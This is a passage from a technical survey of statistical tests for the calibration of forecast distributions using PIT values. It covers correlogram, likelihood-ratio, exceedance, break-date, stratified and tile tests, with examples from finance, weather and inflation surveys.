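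Diebold and colleagues draw a correlogram for each of the first four powers of z − z̄. Dependence in the first power suggests that the forecasts miss predictable movements in the centre of the distribution, and dependence in the second suggests that they miss predictable changes in volatility. The third and fourth powers are meant to reveal predictable changes in skewness and tail weight.

They tried the method on the simulated returns mentioned earlier, a series of 8,000 days. Each day's variance was 0.01 plus 0.13 times the previous squared return plus 0.86 times the previous variance, and the shocks came from Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal. They used the first 4,000 days to estimate the forecasting models and the other 4,000 to evaluate four kinds of forecast:

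| Forecast | PIT histogram | Correlograms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal every day | raised in the middle and at both ends | strong dependence in the squares and fourth powers |
| Distribution of the first 4,000 returns, every day | almost flat | dependence still present |
| GARCH model with normal shocks | slightly raised in the middle and at both ends | no dependence |
| GARCH model with Student's t shocks | flat | no dependence |

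The forecasts in the two middle rows each meet only one of the two requirements of complete calibration, uniformity and independence. The long-run distribution gives PIT values that are almost perfectly uniform but not independent. The GARCH model with normal shocks tracks volatility well, so its PIT values show no dependence, but they are not uniform because the shape of its distribution is wrong.

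Diebold and colleagues found similar results for daily S&P 500 returns, estimating models on data from 1962 to 1978 and evaluating 4,298 forecasts for 1979 to 1995. Standard normal forecasts had the same two faults as in the simulation. A GARCH model with normal shocks removed all visible dependence but left the histogram slightly uneven. Student's t shocks made it a little more even.

They took the forecasts as issued and made no allowance for errors in the estimated parameters. They reasoned that many forecasts, such as those from surveys of economists, do not come from a model, and that estimation error is negligible in samples as large as theirs. Tsyplakov agrees with the principle for a different reason, which is that a forecaster who is unsure of the parameters should issue a wider distribution.

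As in a histogram, some bars of a correlogram fall outside their limits by chance. The Box–Pierce test therefore combines the first m bars into one statistic, T·(r_1² + … + r_m²), whose null distribution is approximately chi-squared with m degrees of freedom.

### The choice of power

In the two-regime example, the correlogram of the PIT values themselves does not reveal the fault in the forecast, because the correlation between z_t and z_{t−j} is exactly zero at every lag. The mixture forecast and both true distributions are symmetric around zero, so the average PIT value is 1/2 in both calm and volatile periods. A PIT value of 0.98 yesterday suggests that the market is volatile, which raises the probability of values near 0 and near 1 today by the same amount.

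The squares behave differently. The average of (z − 1/2)² is 0.054 in calm periods and 0.112 in volatile ones. For uniform values the variance of (z − 1/2)² is 1/180. If κ_j is the correlation between the regime at time t and the regime j steps earlier, the correlation between the squares is

κ_j · ((0.112 − 0.054)/2)² · 180 ≈ 0.15 κ_j.

When regimes last hundreds of days, κ_j is close to 1 at short lags, and the squares have an autocorrelation of about 0.15. With 1,000 forecasts the 95% limit is 0.062, so the second correlogram would typically show a long row of bars outside the limits. But each bar in the first correlogram would fall outside the limits only about 6% of the time instead of 5%, however long the sample.

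The reverse happens in the earlier example of a bias that changes sign halfway through the year. The average PIT value is 0.63 in one half and 0.37 in the other, which gives an autocorrelation of about 0.20 at short lags. The average of (z − 1/2)² is the same in both halves, so its correlogram shows no autocorrelation. A tester who checked only one power of z − 1/2 would miss the dependence in one of these two examples.

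Gordy and McNeil (2018), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, found that a similar choice changes the verdict on real banks. Since 2013 US regulators have required banks to report a PIT value for each trading day and each major portfolio. Gordy and McNeil obtained ten such series from six banks, covering between one and three years each. They measured PIT values on the scale of losses, so a value near 1 meant a large loss. Their test uses a regression to check whether the size of today's tail loss is predictable from the PIT values P of the previous four days. They tried four ways of transforming the earlier values. These p-values are for three of the portfolios, from the version of the test that gives equal weight to all loss levels between 98.5% and 99.5%:

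| Transformation of earlier PIT values | Portfolio 101 | Portfolio 103 | Portfolio 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the loss exceeded the 99% VaR | below 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Whether P was below 0.01 or above 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.064 |
| Fourth power of \|2P − 1\| | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Square root of \|2P − 1\| | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.021 |

|2P − 1| measures distance from the middle of the forecast distribution, so it captures volatility in the same way as the square. The fourth power gives more weight to recent extremes in either direction, and Gordy and McNeil found it the most reliable choice. For two other portfolios, the test statistic could not be computed with an indicator of past exceedances, because P never rose above 0.99 and so the indicator never varied.

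These tests also reject if tail losses are too frequent or too rare overall. A rejection is therefore not conclusive evidence of dependence.

### Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test

Berkowitz (2001) proposed a test that needs only three parameters. It has four steps:

1. Convert each PIT value to x_t = Φ⁻¹(z_t), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability z_t. A PIT value of 0.159 becomes −1. If the forecast is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, x_t is simply (y_t − m)/s.
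2. If the forecasts are completely calibrated, the x_t are independent standard normal variables. Fit the more general model x_t − μ = ρ(x_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t, where ε_t is normal with mean 0 and variance σ².
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the fitted model, which is the log of the probability density it gives to the data. Do the same with μ = 0, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.
4. Double the difference. Under the null hypothesis the result is approximately chi-squared with 3 degrees of freedom, and the test rejects at the 5% level above 7.81.

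To test independence alone, the tester fixes only ρ at zero and estimates the other two parameters. The statistic is then approximately −T·ln(1 − ρ̂²), with 1 degree of freedom, where ρ̂ is the estimate of ρ. With 250 forecasts and ρ̂ = 0.15, the statistic is 5.7 and the p-value is 0.017.

The test can be powerful in short samples because it is designed to detect a few specific faults. A year of daily forecasts with the bias that changes sign would give ρ̂ of about 0.2 and a statistic of about 15, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. But the test has almost no power in the two-regime example. The x_t have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole sample and are uncorrelated over time, so the best-fitting values of the three parameters are those of the null hypothesis. When the sample is half calm and half volatile, the full test rejects about 6% of the time and the independence test about 8%, and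 more data do not raise these rates.

Testing the squares fills this gap. Tsyplakov derives two conditions from the log score. If the forecasts are efficient, no adjustment based on information w available at the time can raise the average score. For shifts of the distribution, this means that the average of x_t·w is zero, and for stretches that the average of (x_t² − 1)·w is zero. Berkowitz's autoregression uses the first condition with w = x_{t−1}. Using the second with w = x_{t−1}² would detect the two-regime forecaster, because x_t² has an autocorrelation of about 0.14 when regimes persist. If either condition fails, the forecaster also learns what to adjust.

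Berkowitz proposed a version for regulators that treats all PIT values outside the tail of the distribution as a single category and fits μ and σ to those in the tail. Gordy and McNeil found in simulations that this kind of likelihood-ratio test rejects calibrated forecasts too often. A score test had similar power and did not reject them too often. It requires no fitting because it uses only the slope of the likelihood at the null values.

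### Tests on threshold exceedances

Banks often record only whether a loss exceeded the VaR. If the forecast distributions are ideal, exceedances of any given quantile occur independently and at the stated rate. Christoffersen (1998) tests this against a simple form of dependence, in which the probability of an exceedance today depends only on whether there was one yesterday.

Let n_01 be the number of days with an exceedance that follow a day without one, let n_11 be the number with an exceedance that follow another exceedance, and define n_00 and n_10 in the same way for days without an exceedance. The estimated probabilities of an exceedance after a quiet day and after an exceedance are

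π_01 = n_01/(n_00 + n_01) and π_11 = n_11/(n_10 + n_11).

If exceedances are independent, both equal the overall rate π. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from allowing two rates:

2 · [n_00 ln(1 − π_01) + n_01 ln π_01 + n_10 ln(1 − π_11) + n_11 ln π_11 − (n_00 + n_10) ln(1 − π) − (n_01 + n_11) ln π].

Under independence, the test statistic is approximately chi-squared with 1 degree of freedom. Christoffersen adds a similar statistic to test whether π equals the stated rate. The sum of the two statistics, with 2 degrees of freedom, tests independence and the rate together.

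The test result often depends on a few days. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts of the 5% quantile produce 50 exceedances. Under independence, about 2.5 of them would directly follow another. If five do, the statistic is 2.2 and the test does not reject (p-value 0.14). If six do, the statistic is 4.05 and the test rejects (p-value 0.044). In the two-regime example with long regimes, the expected number of exceedances that directly follow another is only 4.6, although outcomes fall below the quantile 21 times as often in volatile periods as in calm ones.

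Much of the evidence for dependence in that example is at longer lags, which the test doesn't cover. An exceedance raises the probability of another one for weeks afterward. Engle and Manganelli (2004) therefore regress each day's exceedance on those of several earlier days and on earlier VaR figures. Others test the waiting times between exceedances, which follow a geometric distribution if exceedances are independent.

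These tests have found faults in forecasts over long samples. Gordy and McNeil report that O'Brien and Szerszeń studied five large US banks and rejected independence of VaR exceedances during the financial crisis for four of them. Gordy and McNeil also cite a study of four business lines at a single bank to show that such tests have little power with two or three years of data.

### Tests on pairs of PIT values

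A tester can avoid choosing a power or a threshold by examining the joint distribution of z_{t−j} and z_t. If the forecasts are completely calibrated, the pair (z_{t−j}, z_t) is equally likely to fall anywhere in the unit square, so its joint density is 1 throughout.

Different faults distort this flat surface in different ways. Dividing each side of the square into five equal bands gives 25 cells, each of which should contain 4% of the pairs. In the two-regime example with long regimes, each of the four corner cells contains about 4.6%, because an extreme value, high or low, is more likely after another extreme value. Cells that combine an outer band with the middle band contain about 3.5%. When the bias changes sign, each of the two corner cells where both values are low or both are high contains 5.7% of the pairs, and each of the other two corner cells contains 2.5%.

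Hong and Li (2005) estimate the joint density by smoothing the observed pairs. Their statistic is based on the total squared distance of the estimate ĝ_j from 1,

M(j) = ∫∫ (ĝ_j(u, v) − 1)² du dv.

They subtract the value expected by chance from the test statistic, divide by the statistic's standard deviation, and compare the result with the standard normal distribution. Only large positive results count against the forecasts. The joint density of the PIT values equals 1 only if the values are uniform and independent at that lag, so the test can detect either fault. The tester must choose how much to smooth the density estimate, and a test that allows for every kind of distortion usually needs more data than one designed to detect the fault actually present.

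Autocontours, which González-Rivera, Senyuz and Yoldas introduced in 2011, replace the estimated surface with simple counts. In the version for PIT values, the tester draws a square with one corner at the origin and side √α. It should contain a share α of the pairs. For α = 1% the side is 0.1. Neighbouring pairs share a PIT value, so the counts are not independent, and the variance of the observed share is approximately

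[α(1 − α) + 2α^{3/2}(1 − √α)]/T.

In the two-regime example, about 1.5% of pairs fall in the 1% square. With 1,000 pairs, that is 15 instead of the expected 10, an excess of only about 1.5 standard deviations. With 4,000 pairs, the excess is about three standard deviations. Counting pairs in several squares and at several lags shows where in the distribution the dependence lies.

### A forecaster that no PIT test can catch

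A forecaster can have independent, uniform PIT values and still be wrong every time. Arnold and colleagues adapt an example by Gneiting and colleagues, the "unfocused" forecaster. The outcome is Y_t = Y_{t−1} + e_t, where the e_t are independent standard normal variables. The ideal forecast is a normal distribution with mean Y_{t−1} and variance 1. The unfocused forecaster tosses a coin, shifts half of this distribution up or down by 1, and issues

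F_t(y) = ½Φ(y − Y_{t−1}) + ½Φ(y − Y_{t−1} − η_t),

where η_t is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

To see that the PIT values are uniform, write

G₊(x) = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) and G₋(x) = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x + 1).

The PIT value is G₊(e_t) after an upward shift and G₋(e_t) after a downward one. Since G₊(x + 1) = G₋(x), if G₋ reaches p at the point x, G₊ reaches it at x + 1. Therefore

Pr(z_t ≤ p) = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x + 1) = G₋(x) = p.

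The shocks and the coin tosses are independent across periods, so the PIT values are too. The correlograms and the tests of Berkowitz, Christoffersen, and Hong and Li reject at no more than their normal rates, regardless of sample size.

The forecasts are nevertheless poor. After an upward shift, outcomes fall below the 5% quantile 9.0% of the time and above the 95% quantile 1.0% of the time, and after a downward shift these rates are reversed. The log score averages 0.111 per forecast below the ideal forecaster's, compared with 0.093 below for the two-regime forecaster.

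Anyone who compares the forecast with the previous outcome can see which way the forecaster shifted it. The average PIT value is 0.37 after upward shifts and 0.63 after downward ones, so comparing the two groups would detect the fault in about 94% of samples of 50 forecasts. The direction of the shift cannot be recovered from the PIT values alone, because each one gives only the outcome's position within the forecast distribution.

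Wilkinson and Ferro call a sequence of forecasts auto-calibrated if each forecast is the true distribution of its outcome given that forecast and all earlier forecasts and outcomes. They prove that a sequence is auto-calibrated if and only if each PIT value is uniform and independent of all earlier outcomes and of all forecasts up to and including the current one. Complete calibration requires independence only from earlier PIT values. Auto-calibration therefore implies complete calibration, but the unfocused forecaster is completely calibrated without being auto-calibrated.

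Adding other forecasters' predictions to the test does not necessarily help. In a one-period version of the example, Strähl and Ziegel compare the unfocused forecaster with one who knows the true mean, a climatological one, and one who reports the mean with the wrong sign. The unfocused forecaster's PIT value is uniform even given the other three forecasts, because none of them contains information about the coin toss, so the tester has to include the unfocused forecaster's own forecast.

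One test of auto-calibration fits a logistic regression at each level p, using the forecast's own p-quantile to predict whether z_t is at most p. If the forecast is auto-calibrated, the predicted probability is p regardless of the quantile, so the slope is zero and the intercept is ln(p/(1 − p)). The procedure adjusts the p-values for the number of levels tested, so the tester can see which parts of the distribution are miscalibrated.

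Complete calibration is sufficient if the forecaster uses only the outcome's own past and the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing. In that case F_1 is fixed in advance, so z_1 determines y_1. The first outcome determines F_2, so z_2 determines y_2, and so on. Knowing the past PIT values is then equivalent to knowing the past outcomes. If z_t is uniform and independent of the earlier PIT values,

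Pr(Y_t ≤ y | past outcomes) = Pr(z_t ≤ F_t(y) | past PIT values) = F_t(y),

so the forecast is ideal given the past of the series. This covers a GARCH model or a trailing window fitted to a single series of returns. It does not cover weather forecasts based on physical models, or inflation forecasts that include expert judgement. For these, Tsyplakov treats uniform and independent PIT values as a necessary condition, which a miscalibrated forecaster may also meet.

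## Testing calibration on separate stretches of time

The most direct way to find when forecasts were miscalibrated is to split the sample into sub-intervals and test calibration in each. A correlogram can show that PIT values depend on one another, but it doesn't show when the forecasts were miscalibrated.

### Cuts fixed in advance

Suppose a tester has 1,000 one-day-ahead forecasts and divides them into ten sub-intervals of 100 before looking at the PIT values. The forecasts are ideal except in one sub-interval, where their mean is too low by 0.3 standard deviations. The tester compares the average PIT value in each sub-interval with 1/2. For ideal forecasts, the average of 100 PIT values has a standard error of 0.029. In the biased sub-interval, the expected average is 0.584, which is 2.9 standard errors above 1/2.

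If the tester runs each of the ten tests at the 5% level, ideal forecasts fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. As with the split series of multi-step forecasts, the Bonferroni correction keeps this probability to at most α by running each of m tests at level α/m. This holds even if the tests are dependent, because the probability that at least one of m events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

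| Test | Threshold in standard errors | False rejections of ideal forecasts | Detects the biased sub-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 1.96 | 5% | 15% |
| Ten sub-intervals, each at 5% | 1.96 | 40% | 83% |
| Ten sub-intervals, each at 0.5% | 2.81 | 4.9% | 54% |

The correction reduces power. To get back to 83%, the biased sub-interval would need about 167 forecasts instead of 100. Even so, the corrected test is much more powerful than the whole-sample test, in which nine good sub-intervals dilute the bias. If several sub-intervals are miscalibrated, Holm's version of the correction recovers some of the lost power. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m−1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

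The same design detects the miscalibration of the two-regime forecaster, whose pooled PIT values are exactly uniform. If each of ten sub-intervals of 100 forecasts lies within one regime, the five-band chi-squared test at the 0.5% level rejects uniformity in about 40% of the sub-intervals. It rejects in at least one sub-interval in about 99% of samples, while the same test on the pooled sample rejects in 4.5%.

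The tester must choose the cuts and the test before seeing the PIT values. The tester can then name every sub-interval that fails, with at most a 5% risk that any of them is calibrated. The test can date a fault only to within a sub-interval, and badly placed cuts can make the fault harder to detect. If the 100 biased forecasts straddle a cut, with 50 on each side, the detection rate falls from 54% to about 17%. The tile test in the next section also fixes its cuts in advance, but it divides the PIT scale as well as time and combines all the cells into one statistic.

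### Cuts suggested by the data

An outside event, such as a new version of a weather model or a pandemic, can be the reason to split the PIT values at a particular date. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024), which is about comparing forecasters, treats the COVID-19 recession as such an event. Its test for a known date compares the discrepancy at that date with those at other dates. If the date is unknown, the problem becomes outlier detection, and a large discrepancy somewhere in the sample is no longer surprising.

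Testers often choose less carefully where to split the sample. Diebold, Tay and Wallis (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for probabilities of different inflation rates. The forecasters generally overestimated the probability of a large negative inflation shock, and in the later years of the sample they overestimated the probability of a large shock in either direction. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, object to the ad hoc choice of periods in this comparison, which need not match the dates when the forecasts changed. If testers choose the periods after looking at the data, the test must also allow for that choice.

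Sliding a window along the sample until a test rejects raises the chance of rejecting ideal forecasts. A window of 100 forecasts has 901 possible positions in a sample of 1,000. These include the ten fixed sub-intervals, so ideal forecasts fail at least one test more than 40% of the time if each test uses the 5% level. Picking the worst-looking stretch from a plot and testing only that also raises the chance of a false rejection, because the tester has already searched the sample by eye.

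A Bonferroni correction would control the overall error rate by running each of the 901 tests at the 0.0055% level. This would raise the threshold to 4.03 standard errors, and the test on the window that exactly covers the biased stretch would reject only about 13% of the time. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 forecasts, so there are effectively far fewer than 901 separate tests. Repeating a test as new outcomes arrive also raises the error rate, and sequential tests are designed to control it.

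### The largest discrepancy over all break dates

A better approach is to make the search part of the test. The tester computes a statistic comparing the forecasts before and after each possible break date, then keeps the largest. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes this as basing inference on the date with the most evidence of instability. The critical value comes from the null distribution of the maximum, so it accounts for the search and for the similarity between statistics at neighbouring dates.

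Andrews published such a test in 1993. Let τ be the fraction of the sample before the break, m₁ and m₂ the average PIT values before and after it, and s² their variance. The statistic is the largest value of

T · τ(1 − τ) · (m₁ − m₂)²/s²

over τ, usually from 0.15 to 0.85, because the averages become unreliable if very few forecasts lie on one side. If the tester knows the date, the 5% threshold is 3.84. After a search over the middle 70% of the sample, it is about 8.7. A Bonferroni correction for 71 dates would put it at 11.5.

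Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, applied Andrews' test to the PIT values and to their squares. They evaluated many models that issued normal distributions and found some evidence of instability, especially for forecasts one year ahead, and more for output growth than for inflation. *Mixing it up* (2024), a study of inflation risk, follows them in testing for breaks in the mean and variance of the PIT values.

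The choice between z² and (z − 1/2)² matters a great deal here. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts by the two-regime forecaster cover 500 calm days and then 500 volatile ones. Andrews' statistic for z² would typically be about 10, barely above the threshold, but for (z − 1/2)² it would be about 150. The reason is that

z² = (z − 1/2)² + (z − 1/2) + 1/4,

and the middle term adds noise with fifteen times the variance of the first term but no information about volatility. Rossi and Sekhposyan themselves recommend replacing the test on moments with their 2013 test, which examines the whole distribution.

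### Rossi and Sekhposyan's test

The null hypothesis of the 2013 test is that the PIT value is uniform at every date. The test has one building block. For each level r between 0 and 1, let

ξ_t(r) = 1{z_t ≤ r} − r,

where the indicator 1{z_t ≤ r} is 1 if z_t is at most r and 0 otherwise. For calibrated forecasts, ξ_t(r) averages zero. The partial-sample process adds these terms up over the first fraction τ of the T forecasts:

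Ψ(τ, r) = (1/√T) · [ξ_1(r) + … + ξ_{τT}(r)].

From it Rossi and Sekhposyan compute

Q(τ, r) = [Ψ(τ, r) − τΨ(1, r)]² + Ψ(1, r)².

The first term measures instability. Used alone, it gives a test, adapted from work by Inoue, of whether the distribution of the PIT values is constant over time. The second term measures average miscalibration over the whole sample, and using only that term gives Corradi and Swanson's test of average calibration.

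The Kolmogorov–Smirnov form of the test takes the largest value of Q over all τ and r. The Cramér–von Mises form takes the average of Q over both, so it responds more to moderate discrepancies spread over many levels and dates. In practice, Rossi and Sekhposyan use nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and 71 break dates, from τ = 0.15 to 0.85. To test only one part of the distribution, a user can restrict r, for example to levels below 0.25.

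If a and b are the shares of PIT values at or below r before and after the break, and c is the share in the whole sample, then

Q(τ, r) = T · [τ²(1 − τ)²(a − b)² + (c − r)²].

If the share is wrong by the same amount e throughout, Q = T·e². If it is too low by e in the first half and too high by e in the second, a − b = −2e, c = r and Q = T·e²/4 at the midpoint. In the joint test, offsetting errors therefore contribute a quarter as much to Q as constant errors of the same size. For 500 calm days followed by 500 volatile ones, Q is about 1.6 at r = 0.2. The average term alone exceeds 1.85 in 5% of samples of independent, uniform PIT values if r runs over every level, so 1,000 forecasts is borderline. With 2,000 calm days and 2,000 volatile ones, Q is about 6.2 and the test should reject.

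#### Dependence and estimation error

A forecaster may use only part of the available information. Suppose that

y_t = 0.2·y_{t−1} + 0.2·y_{t−2} + e_t,

where the e_t are independent standard normal shocks, and the forecaster looks only at y_{t−1}. A forecast with the correct distribution given y_{t−1} has PIT values that are uniform at every date but dependent. Econometricians call this dynamic misspecification. Rossi and Sekhposyan deliberately count such forecasts as correct, although they are not completely calibrated. Their critical values therefore have to allow for dependence, which also makes the test usable for forecasts several steps ahead.

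They simulate the critical values in four steps:

1. Estimate the covariance of the ξ_t(r) across the nine levels, including covariances between neighbouring dates. The usual tool is the Newey–West estimator, which gives less weight to longer lags.
2. Adjust for errors in the forecasting model's estimated parameters. The adjustment grows with the ratio of evaluated forecasts to observations used for estimation, and vanishes if that ratio is close to zero.
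3. Draw random normal values with the covariances that the two terms of Q have under the null hypothesis, and compute the test statistic from them.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile as the 5% critical value.

When regimes last a long time, it is unclear whether a run of bad forecasts is dependence, which the test allows, or instability. If regimes switch at random, the mixture forecaster issues the correct distribution given that it observes nothing, and the runs of bad forecasts are a form of dependence. If the regime dates are fixed, the same forecasts are wrong on every date. In a finite sample, the test's result depends largely on the number of lags in the covariance estimate. With a few lags, the test treats runs of hundreds of days as instability, but with enough lags to span a whole regime, it may not reject.

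#### Size and power

In simulations at the 5% level, with 500 repetitions each and 100 to 1,000 forecasts, both forms of the test rejected correctly specified forecasts 2% to 5% of the time. When the forecaster ignored y_{t−2}, as in the example above, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov form rejected 6% to 10% of the time and the Cramér–von Mises form 7% to 12%. The test therefore accounts for dependence imperfectly, and a p-value just below 0.05 is weaker evidence than it appears.

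To measure power, Rossi and Sekhposyan issued normal forecasts for 100 periods from a model estimated on at least 500 observations. In one design, a skewed shock made the outcomes non-normal throughout. In another, the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes rose by half and later fell to half their original values. In a third, the skewed shock appeared only near the end. The rejection rates for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov forms were:

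| Fault | Joint test | Average calibration only | Constancy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape throughout | 73% | 77% | 4% |
| Mean and spread change | 66% | 52% | 88% |
| Wrong shape in the last 20 forecasts | 27% | 21% | 33% |
| Wrong shape in the last 40 forecasts | 78% | 63% | 72% |

The joint test is rarely the most powerful, but it has reasonable power against each kind of fault, whereas the constancy test cannot detect a fault that stays constant over time. The test of average calibration still does fairly well because none of these designs makes the errors of different periods cancel. The designs therefore give little evidence about the joint test's power when errors do cancel and leave the pooled histogram even.

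A search for one break date can also miss calibration errors that alternate. When 2,000 calm days are followed by 2,000 volatile ones, the instability term at r = 0.2 peaks at about 6.2. If the same 4,000 days instead switch regimes every 500 days, the errors cancel before they build up, and the peak is only about 0.4. Fixed sub-intervals of 100 days would detect either pattern equally well.

#### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

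Rossi and Sekhposyan fitted a normal distribution to each of the survey's average forecast distributions for US inflation and output growth, then applied the test. The inflation forecasts for the current year run from late 1968 to 2011, and the other series start in 1981. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, with asterisks marking rejections at the 5% level, and the quarter when the joint statistic peaks.

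| Forecast | Joint test | Average calibration only | Constancy only | Peak of the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 13.35* | 12.50* | 0.86* | 1979, second quarter |
| Inflation, next year | 11.38* | 10.27* | 1.72* | 1995, fourth quarter |
| Output growth, current year | 2.40* | 2.31* | 0.75* | 1985, fourth quarter |
| Output growth, next year | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1998, fourth quarter |

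Most of each significant joint statistic comes from average miscalibration, so a pooled test would also have rejected these forecasts. For current-year inflation, a value of 12.50 over 173 surveys means that the share of PIT values at or below one of the nine levels was off by about 27 percentage points. The joint test also gives information about when calibration changed. Histograms on either side of the peak show that current-year inflation forecasts were much better calibrated before mid-1979 and severely overstated the risk of extreme inflation afterwards. The peak falls in the quarter before Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve and began to bring inflation down.

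Point forecasts changed at about the same time. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, reports that the survey's forecasts two quarters ahead were too low between 1970 and 1980 and then too high for two decades, so their bias changed sign. Rossi also warns that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in how well it forecasts, so the tester should examine the forecasts themselves.

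The break dates are only rough. Rossi and Sekhposyan say that the peak "may provide an indication" of a break, and they give no margin of error. For current-year output growth, the joint statistic peaks in 1985 but the constancy statistic peaks in 2004. The sample also contains less information than one would expect from 173 surveys, because surveys in the same year forecast the same annual figure. The longest series covers only 44 annual outcomes.

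The user chooses the levels r, the range of break dates and the number of lags before running this test. A rejection shows that the forecasts were miscalibrated during at least part of the sample. The user has to compare the histograms before and after the peak to find out whether the forecasts improved, worsened or changed from one fault to another.

### Grouping by season or forecast situation

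Many faults recur under the same conditions instead of lasting for one continuous period. For example, a weather model may forecast temperatures that are too high every winter. Stratification groups forecasts made in similar situations and tests each group, or stratum, for uniformity. *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* (Bröcker, 2008) groups temperature forecasts by the score each would earn on average if it were right. The forecasts with the best expected scores were the least reliable, with both a bias and too little spread.

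The variable that defines the strata must not itself push PIT values toward one end of the scale. Season, or any measurement available when the forecast is issued, is safe. Grouping by the outcome alone distorts the histogram even for an ideal forecast, because on days that turn out warm, the temperature tends to lie in the upper part of the forecast distribution. Grouping by the ensemble average also distorts it, because when an ensemble's 50 members happen by chance to be warm, the outcome tends to rank low among them. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, avoid this by grouping by the average of the members and the outcome together, which treats the outcome as one more member.

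Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue tested five-day temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts at six places over four winters, about 360 days in all. They used only winters because the test assumes that the ranks behave in a stable way over time, which the seasonal cycle would violate. A 50-member ensemble has 51 possible ranks, so three strata contain 153 counts with more than 11,000 covariances, too many to estimate from 360 days. They therefore summarised each stratum's histogram by two numbers, one measuring its slope and the other its U shape. They estimated the covariances of these six numbers, allowing for dependence up to four days apart, and combined the numbers into a chi-squared statistic with 6 degrees of freedom.

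At Beauvais in France, the pooled histogram looked flat and the test did not reject calibration (p-value 0.23). Stratifying by temperature gave a p-value of 0.011. The bias ran in opposite directions in cold and warm conditions, so it had cancelled in the pooled histogram. Stratifying by forecast wind speed gave a p-value of 0.15, so the result depends on choosing a variable related to the bias. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue tried both variables at all six places, 12 tests in all. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0042, which the Beauvais result would not meet, so the evidence for conditional bias at Beauvais is weak.

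The user has to choose the stratifying variable, the number of strata and the features of the histogram to test. A rejection indicates under what conditions calibration may have failed, but not in which years. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue find it difficult to tell which stratum caused a rejection, because the strata depend on one another. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would still be valid, but would lose some power.

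Testing calibration within strata can detect miscalibration that a search for one break date misses. If calm and volatile periods alternate, grouping days by the average size of returns over the previous month puts most calm days in one stratum and most volatile days in another, however many times the market switches. But a one-time fault, such as a six-month coding error, is spread across the strata and may go unnoticed.

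### Cumulative deviations

Strata require boundaries, and the boundaries can be arbitrary. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, removes them by adding up the deviations in order of the forecast value. For forecasts q_t of the α-quantile, the running sum is

V(x) = Σ (1{y_t ≤ q_t} − α) / √(α(1 − α)T),

where the sum covers all forecasts with q_t ≤ x. The indicator is the same as 1{z_t ≤ α}, so the terms are those of Rossi and Sekhposyan's process at r = α, sorted by forecast value instead of date. The test statistic is the largest distance of V from zero. For calibrated one-step-ahead forecasts, V behaves like a random walk, and the 5% threshold is 2.24. The theory requires forecasts that vary continuously. In simulations with 91 to 728 forecasts, the test rejected calibrated ones 3.2% to 5.1% of the time.

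Bröcker applied the cumulative test to 1,000 one-day temperature forecasts for Nuremberg. Outcomes fell below the median forecast too often when the forecast was colder than normal for the season, and too rarely when it was warmer. These errors cancelled out, so a test of the overall rate gave a p-value of about 0.2, while the cumulative test gave 0.001. However, the cumulative test's power depends on the kind of miscalibration. In one simulation with forecasts of a yes-or-no event, a simple regression of the errors on the forecasts had more power.

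Summing in date order instead shows when a quantile forecast failed. In the example of 500 calm and 500 volatile days, the sum for the 5% quantile falls to about −3.3 by day 500, well past the threshold, and then climbs back to zero. Its slope shows the direction and size of the error, and its turning point shows when the error changed. The user chooses only the quantile level in advance. If the regimes alternate every 500 days over 4,000 days, the sum typically gets only about 1.65 from zero and the test may not reject, although a plot of the sum may still show the zigzag.

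## The tile test

If forecasts are completely calibrated, a plot of the PIT values against time should look evenly scattered. The tile test turns this visual check into a number. Zumbach described it in the 2020 preprint that compared risk forecasts for UBS, and *Quantitative Finance* published the paper in 2021.

### The algorithm

1. Compute the PIT values z_1, …, z_T and put them in date order.
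2. Divide the sample into J consecutive intervals of m forecasts each, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into K bands of equal width. (Zumbach writes T_t for J and T_z for K.) This cuts the plot into J·K tiles.
3. Count the PIT values in each tile. Let n_jk be the count in interval j and band k.
4. Subtract the expected count, m/K, from each count and take the root mean square of the differences:

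R = √[ (1/(JK)) · Σ (n_jk − m/K)² ],

where the sum covers all the tiles.

5. Compare R with its null distribution to obtain the p-value.
6. Repeat with longer and shorter intervals.

Public holidays make some intervals slightly shorter than others, so Zumbach uses the actual number of forecasts in each interval, divided by K, as the expected count.

The idea for the tile test comes from tests of random number generators. Zumbach credits Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, which groups successive outputs into pairs or longer vectors and checks that they fill a square or cube evenly. *Sparse serial tests of uniformity for random number generators* (1998) studies a family of such tests, which divide the cube into cells of equal volume, count the points in each cell and add up some function of the counts. The tile test sums the squared deviations from the expected count and uses time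 as one axis in place of a generator output. This makes it sensitive to faults that last for a while, whereas pairs of successive values reveal dependence at a single lag.

David and Zumbach (2023), in *Multivariate backtests and copulas for risk evaluation*, later went back to a square in which both coordinates of each point are random. They transformed the returns of two assets so that the points should fill the square evenly if the model of the assets' joint behaviour is right, and counted the points in each tile of a 10 × 10 grid.

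### The variance of a tile count

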